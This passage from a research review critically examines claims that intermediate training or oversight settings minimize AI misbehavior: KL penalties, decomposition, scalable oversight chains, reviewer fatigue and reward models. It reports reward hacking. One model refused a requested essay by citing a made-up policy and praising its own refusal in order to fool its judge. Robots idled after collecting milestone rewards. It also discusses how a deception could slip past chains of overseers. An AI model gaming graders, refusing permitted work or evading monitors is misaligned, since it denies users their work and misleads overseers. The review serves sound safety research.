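The moderate penalty is clearly best among the final models, and with enough runs both contrasts would be significant. But the model trained without a penalty reached a divergence of 7 before ending at 50, and a copy saved at 7 would also have a gain of 1.36. The team needed to limit the optimization, and stopping earlier would have done that as well as the penalty did. A claim about KL penalties therefore has to specify whether it compares final models or the best saved copies.

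Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence a model had reached. At a given divergence, models trained with a penalty had higher proxy rewards but no measurable improvement in gold reward. They compare the effect of the penalty to early stopping and warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. Their experiment does not show an optimum at an intermediate penalty weight or a trade-off between two outcomes.

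The sweep by Rafailov and colleagues comes closer to showing an interior optimum, because they varied the penalty weight directly. After one pass through the data, moderate divergences generally had the best win rates, so both weak and strong penalties did worse. But the models with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, so stopping them early would have recovered some, perhaps all, of the loss. They also measured the quality of summaries, so even a clear peak wouldn't show that a middle penalty minimizes misbehavior.

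### Sweeps of the penalty weight

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model setup with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a smaller judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight, so the sweep shows neither an interior minimum nor a trade-off optimum. It covers only one judge and one starting model, and a weight above 0.1 might have had more effect.

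The same project shows that a gold reward can rise for the wrong reason. When the team trained the Llama model against a judge that reasons before it gives a score, the gold score rose throughout training. But when they read 100 of the model's answers, they found that it had learned to trick the judge. For instance, when asked for a 350-word essay about habits, it refused, cited a made-up policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, as did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the model beat the baseline in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons. A gold curve without a downturn is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves well, unless someone also reads the answers.

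A second sweep measured misbehavior directly. It comes from the experiments on hidden traits described earlier, in which Liu and colleagues (a different team) trained student models on number sequences from a malicious teacher. This was supervised training, without a reward. They added a KL penalty with five different weights and measured both misaligned answers and accuracy on the number task:

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
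|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers (%) | 29.5 | 26.3 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| Task accuracy (%) | 99.9 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 87.6 |

Misbehavior falls with each increase in the penalty weight, so there is no interior minimum. There is also little reason to expect one at higher weights, because a strong enough penalty keeps the student as it was before training, when it gave no misaligned answers.

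At most, the sweep shows that a middle penalty weight can give the best trade-off between accuracy and misalignment. This holds only if avoiding a point of misalignment is worth between about 0.22 and 0.58 points of accuracy. Below that range, using no penalty is best, and above it, the strongest penalty is best. Most people would consider a malicious answer at least as bad as a wrong number, which would put them well above 0.58.

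This trade-off arises partly because the KL penalty doesn't specifically target the hidden trait. The defense mentioned earlier restrains only movement toward that trait, and it cut misaligned answers to about 6.4 percent while leaving accuracy at 99.9 percent. When Liu and colleagues used the KL penalty to get misalignment that low, accuracy fell by about 12 points.

In the third sweep, from *Wrong the Same Way*, the stronger penalty lowered accuracy and increased reward hacking (see the first section), so the sweep shows neither an intermediate setting that minimizes reward hacking nor one that best balances it against accuracy.

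The paper's experiments use 64 multiplication problems and an automatic checker that accepts the right answer to each problem along with certain wrong ones. The hack fraction is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over the problems. At the exact optimum of reward minus KL penalty, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability in the reference model times e^(reward/penalty weight). All accepted answers have the same reward, so changing the penalty weight doesn't change their relative probabilities. In theory, the hack fraction is therefore the same at every positive penalty weight.

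Real training departs from this optimum. The reference model had a hack fraction of about 13 percent. When the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, training reduced the hack fraction to 2.5 percent. Training on the other 63 problems discouraged that answer, and the effect carried over to the one problem because the same network handles all of them. A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the reference model and its higher hack fraction.

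How researchers average the results also matters. If they pool the accepted answers from all 64 problems, the share of wrong answers rises by 5.7 percentage points at the theoretical optimum, even though it stays the same on each problem. This happens because some problems come to contribute more accepted answers than others.

A very strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, so testing the reference shows roughly how much misbehavior to expect at that setting, without any extra training. Stronger penalties helped in the hidden-trait experiment, where the reference model was harmless, but a strong penalty hurt in the multiplication experiment, where the reference hacked more than the trained model did. A middle penalty can minimize misbehavior only if the resulting model misbehaves less than both the reference model and a model trained without a penalty.

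## Claims about decomposition, oversight and training data

An agent that disables a failing test often gets credit for finishing the task, because an automatic checker checks only whether any test fails. A setting can therefore raise both the success rate and the misbehavior rate. Nearly all the experiments behind claims about decomposition measure success, so they can show which setting has the highest success rate but not which one minimizes misbehavior.

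### Dividing one job among several workers

Two or three AI workers did best in Santos's study of value-added tax, which came close to meeting its two-sided standard. Santos gave the same five subtasks to one, two, three or five workers, all running on the same model, and tested each arrangement five times on 40 invented transactions. Two workers beat one worker by 11 percentage points (95 percent interval 1 to 21) and beat five by 6 points (−0.5 to 12.5), though the second interval includes zero.

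Both leads would be significant under the one-sided tests described earlier, with p-values of about .02 and .04. But Santos had committed to a stricter rule, and relaxing it now would mean choosing the test after seeing the result. Santos estimates that a test with adequate power needs about 90 cases.

Santos also recorded the first step that went wrong in each incorrect run, which gives some evidence about the opposing mechanisms. Each arrangement had 200 runs:

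| First error | 1 worker | 2 workers | 3 workers | 5 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country's rules apply | 23 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Tax rate | 0 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Whether seller or customer accounts for the tax | 33 | 19 | 17 | 39 |
| Total | 56 | 34 | 34 | 46 |

A single worker often picked the wrong country. With five workers, most failures came at the last step, where one worker had to reconcile the others' records. This fits the usual argument for a middle setting, although a run that fails early can't also count as a late failure.

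The extra workers also used more tokens. When Santos gave a single agent a budget similar to that of the two workers, it scored 6.5 points lower, but the interval (−16.5 to 2.5) includes zero, so the larger budget could explain the two workers' advantage.

The best number of workers also depended on the kind of failure. When Santos replaced one record with a false one that passed the format checks, accuracy fell to 41 percent with one worker, 35 percent with two or three, and 31 percent with five. When Santos forced a worker to time out and start again, the single worker reached 88 percent, the best result in the study, but used nearly three times as many tokens as usual. Anyone adopting two workers because of the main result should check which of these failures their system has.

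### Splitting a plan into more steps

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a best middle depth. Their theorem limits the probability of success for a plan with several stages:

success ≤ exp(−Σ[η + (ρ − log M)₊])

The sum runs over the stages, each of which adds an unavoidable loss η. The mismatch ρ is the gap between the progress a stage requires and what the agent can deliver, and M is the number of attempts allowed. The subscript plus means a negative value counts as zero. Having too few stages makes ρ large, because each stage requires more than the agent can do, while having too many makes the fixed losses add up. If η is 0.05, twenty stages limit success to 37 percent even with no mismatch.

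The theorem gives only an upper limit on the success rate, and the true rate may not rise and fall with that limit. For example, the limits could be 20, 60, 90, 60 and 30 percent while the true rates were 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 percent, which fall throughout.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation where an agent must add up random numbers to reach 100. They split the target into equal subgoals, trying 14 different numbers of subgoals from 1 to 20, and gave the agent four draws to get within 2 of each subgoal. The agent succeeded most often when the size of the subgoals suited its draws.

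The simulation's rules guarantee failure at the coarse end. The agent with the smallest draws can add at most 8 at a time, so four draws can't bring it near 50, let alone 100. Its curve also has more than one peak. Working through the published rules gives it a success rate of about 39 percent with 5 subgoals, 3 percent with 10 and 12 percent with 20. Subgoals of 10 suit this agent poorly because its draws average 6, so one draw is usually too little and two are often too much. The theory allows several peaks because it requires subgoals to match abilities, and there can be more than one match.

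In a test on real tasks, one model wrote plans with 1 to 10 steps for each of 32 software problems, and another model attempted each problem once with each plan. The success rate peaked at six steps. With only 32 attempts per plan length, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance alone could easily have put the peak at an intermediate length. There was also only one plan of each length per problem, so one badly written plan could lower the success rate for its length. On its own, the experiment doesn't support either the rise in success up to six steps or the fall after it.

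Wang and colleagues also argue that a plan covering only the first few steps can work better than a complete one. Their only evidence from real tasks is one case, in which an agent finished after following a plan for the first three steps but got stuck when it had the full plan.

One of their experiments did measure a kind of misbehavior. A model used incomplete data to describe charts it couldn't see, and a second model judged whether it made unsupported claims. The researchers added 0 to 10 rules to the prompt, with 18 cases for each number of rules. With rules to respect the limits of the data, the rate of unsupported claims stayed near 35 percent. With rules to provide things like detail regardless of the evidence, it rose from 20 to almost 90 percent. Neither curve has a minimum in the middle. The different starting points are probably noise, because the prompts should be identical when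 there are no rules.

### Rewarding a robot for more milestones

The best evidence that both too little and too much decomposition hurt performance comes from robotics. Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *StructRL*, trained a simulated kitchen robot with reinforcement learning. The robot earned a reward for finishing a task and smaller rewards for milestones along the way, such as grasping a straw. They varied the average number of milestones per task:

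| Milestones per task | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 29 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (%) | 40.2 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 37.6 |

Each figure comes from one trained robot, although Yin and colleagues repeated some of the evaluations, which typically varied by about a point.

The order of the results is some evidence that the pattern isn't due to chance differences between training runs. If the number of milestones made no difference, eight results would rise to a single peak and then fall only about one time in 300. If success leveled off at five milestones, the last five results would come out in strictly falling order one time in 120. The second figure understates the probability of a chance decline, because the peak was identified from the same data, but the decline is still unlikely to be pure chance.

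It is less clear whether the milestones themselves caused the decline. A robot that keeps pace with the human demonstrations gets a reward of roughly 0.3 for each milestone and 2 for finishing the task. It can earn about 1.5 from 5 milestones but more than 15 from 52, so with 52 the reward for finishing adds little. When Yin and colleagues capped the total milestone reward in the 14-milestone setting, success rose from 44.1 to 47.7 percent, which closed more than half of the gap to the best setting.

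Moving the rewards in the five-milestone version to earlier points in each movement lowered success from 50.4 to 47.4 percent, so the timing of the rewards matters even when their number stays the same. To measure the effect of finer milestones, a team would have to hold both the total reward and its timing roughly constant.

Some robots collected their milestone rewards and then stood idle until time ran out. This is reward hacking, and the success rate doesn't distinguish it from trying and failing. If the eight robots still exist, someone could count how often each one idles without training any new ones. Idling might well increase with every added milestone, in which case having no milestones would be best for avoiding this misbehavior, even though five would be best for success.

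### When the middle is the worst

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, trained simulated household agents on instructions at three levels of detail, from single steps to broad goals, and tested each agent at the level it had trained on. Three kinds of agent all did worst with the medium instructions. The paper calls this a U-shape, which here means the middle setting is the worst, because the measured outcome is success.

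The researchers think agents given broad instructions learn to ignore them because they can more easily guess what to do from the scene. To check this, they removed the instructions. Success fell by 36 points for agents trained on detailed instructions and by 20 points for those trained on broad ones. This matters more for safety than the success rates do, because an agent that succeeds without attending to its instructions may not respond when they change.

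Each policy appears to have been trained only once, so neither side of the dip is well established. The dip may also depend on training with a single level of detail. Agents trained on a mixture of levels showed no clear dip and did better in most comparisons.

Huang and colleagues also argue that decomposition depth isn't comparable across tasks. Some tasks have subgoals that interfere with one another and are hard to separate, while others can be divided into any number of trivial steps, so four subtasks may be a fine-grained split of one task and a coarse split of another. They propose measuring width instead, which is the largest number of facts an agent must keep track of at once. Cleaning two shoes, for example, has a width of four, because at one point the agent must remember that it has the rag, that the rag is wet and that one shoe is done, while also tracking its distance to the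 other shoe.

Width was consistently negatively correlated with success on both short and long tasks, while the number of words, objects or verbs in the instructions was not. Computing width requires a complete symbolic description of the task, which few software projects have. Until someone finds a practical substitute, an average over many tasks can hide that the best depth differs between tasks, as in the earlier example of long and short tasks.

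### Looking further ahead, and adding overseers

Developers can also vary how far ahead they count rewards when training an agent. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to choose each step for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, with no credit for later results. This gives an agent little incentive to set up a reward hack that takes several steps. When the researchers counted rewards from further ahead, both performance and reward hacking increased.

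A middle horizon can therefore only be a trade-off, because the shortest one has the least reward hacking.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studies chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. It treats each check as a contest between the two models, estimates how the overseer's chance of winning depends on the gap in ability, and calculates the number of steps that gives the chain the best chance of success.

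An invented example shows how an intermediate number of steps can work best. Suppose the total gap is 800 points on a chess-style rating scale, and an overseer facing a gap of g points succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^((g − 400)/400)). A chain of n steps divides the gap equally, and every step must succeed.

| Steps in the chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at each step (points) | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
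| Chance that every step succeeds | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% | 13% |

The decline occurs because the formula gives even an overseer as capable as the model it checks a 9 percent chance of failure, so every added step brings another chance of failure. If that chance instead fell to zero quickly enough as the gap closed, a longer chain would always be safer. For instance, if the chance of failure were 60 percent at the full gap and shrank with the square of the gap, a chain of 4 steps would succeed 86 percent of the time and a chain of 16 steps 96 percent.

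So the calculation depends on how often an overseer fails when overseeing an equally capable model. Researchers can measure that directly by having one copy of a model oversee another, which takes much less work than building chains of different lengths. They would also need to check whether failures at different steps are independent, because a deception that fools one overseer may fool the next.

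### How much should a tired reviewer see?

The experiments in the first section showed that people become less careful as they review more of an agent's actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to test whether a system should therefore show reviewers fewer actions. An automatic guard gave each of 125 coding actions a risk score and escalated the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent.

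| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The outcome is the harm that oversight is supposed to prevent, and it is higher both above and below the best share. Turan states that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people.

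Fatigue makes the curve turn upward only because this guard has some skill at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. Lowering its threshold mostly adds harmless actions to the reviewer's queue, and these tire the reviewer before the remaining dangerous ones arrive. If the guard had no such skill, every place in the queue would be equally likely to hold a dangerous action. Since the reviewer always has some chance of catching it, the reviewer would then always catch more in total with a longer queue.

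The best share of actions to escalate also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Turan chose difficult cases, and by Turan's own labels 83 of the 125 actions (66 percent) needed approval or blocking. A guard that matched those labels exactly would escalate 66 percent of all the actions. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary use, so the 64 percent figure doesn't show what share a company should escalate.

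Real reviewers also start from a much lower detection rate. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, even fresh testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, and tired ones missed nearly all of them. This decline supports the assumption of fatigue, but comparing early and late requests under the same review policy can't show which policy lets the least danger through.

A direct test would randomly assign people to review all of an agent's commands, the riskiest 30 percent, or the riskiest 5 percent. Researchers would plant one dangerous command in each session before the guard sorts the commands, and count it as missed if the guard never escalates it. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 10 percent and 5 percent would take about 340 people in each group, or about 1,020 in total, slightly fewer than Anthropic recruited.

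Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller that tells an agent when to ask the user, search for information or act. They compared five rules for limiting the controller's interventions and found that performance was closely associated with how often it overrode the agent. Their preferred rule, which hands control back once the controller has made the same choice three times in a row, was the only one that still helped after they reweighted the results by type of task. But the rules differ in when they intervene as well as how often, so they don't form a single scale on which to test an intermediate setting.

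### Ten percent toxic data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li and colleagues reported that small language models steered away from toxicity were least toxic when about 10 percent of their training data was toxic, which they called a sweet spot. They trained the models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with toxic text, testing six toxic shares from 0 to 25 percent with two runs at each. They then steered each finished model by adjusting its internal activity.

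Their explanation involves two effects. A model that has read more toxic text produces more of it, but also forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes steering more effective. Whether these effects produce a minimum depends on how effective steering is at the highest shares. These invented figures show two possibilities:

| Toxic share of training data | 0% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
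| Toxic answers before steering | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| Case A: steering removes | 40% | 80% | 84% |
| Case A: toxic answers left | 6.0% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Case B: steering removes | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Case B: toxic answers left | 6.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

The cases differ only in the percentage of toxic answers that steering removes at the highest share of toxic training data. In case A, it removes 84 percent, and training on 10 percent toxic data leaves the fewest toxic answers. In case B, it removes 90 percent, and raising the share above 10 percent keeps reducing toxic answers.

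Two runs at each share of toxic data can't reliably distinguish the two cases, for the reasons given in the section on sample size. Some toxic data may well make steering work better, and this is the more surprising of the two claims. But the claim that a model developer should stop at 10 percent needs evidence that toxicity after steering rises at higher shares.

Getting that evidence would require training new models on data with 0, 10 and 25 percent toxic text, using perhaps eight new seeds for each percentage, and tuning the steering equally well at all three.

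### Reward models that are too accurate

Chen and colleagues made a similar claim about reward models in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024). They trained language models with reward models of varying accuracy and reported that moderately accurate reward models led to better answers than the most accurate ones.

They reached this conclusion by selecting the best-performing instances and inspecting plots of performance surfaces. This selection can create a false peak. If 60 percent of the reward models have middling accuracy and accuracy makes no difference, the best result will come from one of them 60 percent of the time. A fair comparison would use the average performance at each level of accuracy and separately test the decline from middling to high accuracy.

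A more accurate reward model can still be a worse teacher, as Razin and colleagues explained in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy measures only how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but training also depends on how far apart it scores them. If the model being trained tends to give answers that receive nearly the same score, it gets little guidance and learns slowly.

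When a language model chooses between two answers and gives the better one with probability p, shifting it toward the better answer increases its expected reward at a rate of p(1 − p) times the difference between the two scores. Suppose one reward model ranks every pair correctly but scores the answers only 0.1 apart, while another ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly and scores them 1 apart. The average push toward the better answer is 0.1 with the first and 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, with the second, so the language model initially improves six times as fast with the less accurate reward model.

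With enough training, the perfectly accurate reward model overtakes the less accurate one. Training with it eventually produces the right answer to every question, while training with the other produces the wrong answer to a fifth of them. An experiment that stops early could therefore favor the less accurate model only because it leads to faster learning.

This theory explains how accuracy could be misleading, but it doesn't predict that moderate accuracy is best. It gives no reason for accuracy to be harmful when the spread of scores stays the same. To separate the effects of accuracy and spread, researchers could train several reward models at low, middling and high accuracy, rescale their scores to the same spread, and train with each one until the answers stop improving. They should count each reward model as one observation, since two with the same accuracy can have very different effects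 on training.

### What would settle each claim

The table includes the claims about optimization, KL penalties and reasoning length from earlier sections. "Lower side" means evidence that settings below the middle are worse, and "upper side" means the same for settings above it.

| Setting and source | Outcome measured | Evidence for each side | Cheapest useful experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers (Santos) | Accuracy | Lower side supported; upper side just short of the preset standard | Run 1, 2 and 5 workers on about 90 new cases, with equal token budgets |
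| Steps in a plan (Wang and colleagues) | Task success | Neither side tested separately | Run 1, 6 and 10 steps on new tasks, with several plans of each length |
| Rules in a prompt (Wang and colleagues) | Unsupported claims | No minimum in the middle; flat or rising | Repeat 0, 5 and 10 rules on many more charts |
| Milestones per task (Yin and colleagues) | Task success | Both sides likely, with one training run per value | Count idling in the existing robots, then retrain at 0, 5 and 52 with total reward capped |
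| Detail of instructions (Huang and colleagues) | Task success | The middle is worst | Retrain at all three levels with new seeds |
| How far ahead rewards look (Farquhar and colleagues) | Performance and reward hacking | Hacking only rises; a trade-off | Look for another way to recover the lost performance at the shortest horizon |
| Steps in a chain of overseers (Engels and colleagues) | Calculated success of oversight | Both sides depend on the fitted formula | Measure how often an overseer fails against an equal |
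| Share of actions escalated (Turan) | Dangerous actions let through | Both sides follow from the simulation's assumptions | Randomly assign about 1,020 people to three escalation rates |
| Toxic share of training data (Li and colleagues) | Toxicity after steering | Two runs per value; the upper side is especially uncertain | Train at 0, 10 and 25 percent with eight new seeds each |
| Accuracy of reward models (Chen and colleagues) | Quality of answers | Upper side not tested separately | Compare several reward models per level with equal spread, and train for longer |
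| Amount of optimization | Reward from a gold model | Both sides supported | Count misbehavior in copies saved during training |
| Weight of the KL penalty | Misbehavior and gold reward | No interior minimum of misbehavior found | Test the reference model and an unpenalized one first; add a middle weight only if both misbehave |
| Length of reasoning | Accuracy | Mixed when observed; closer to a plateau when imposed | Impose lengths above and below the usual one on the same questions |
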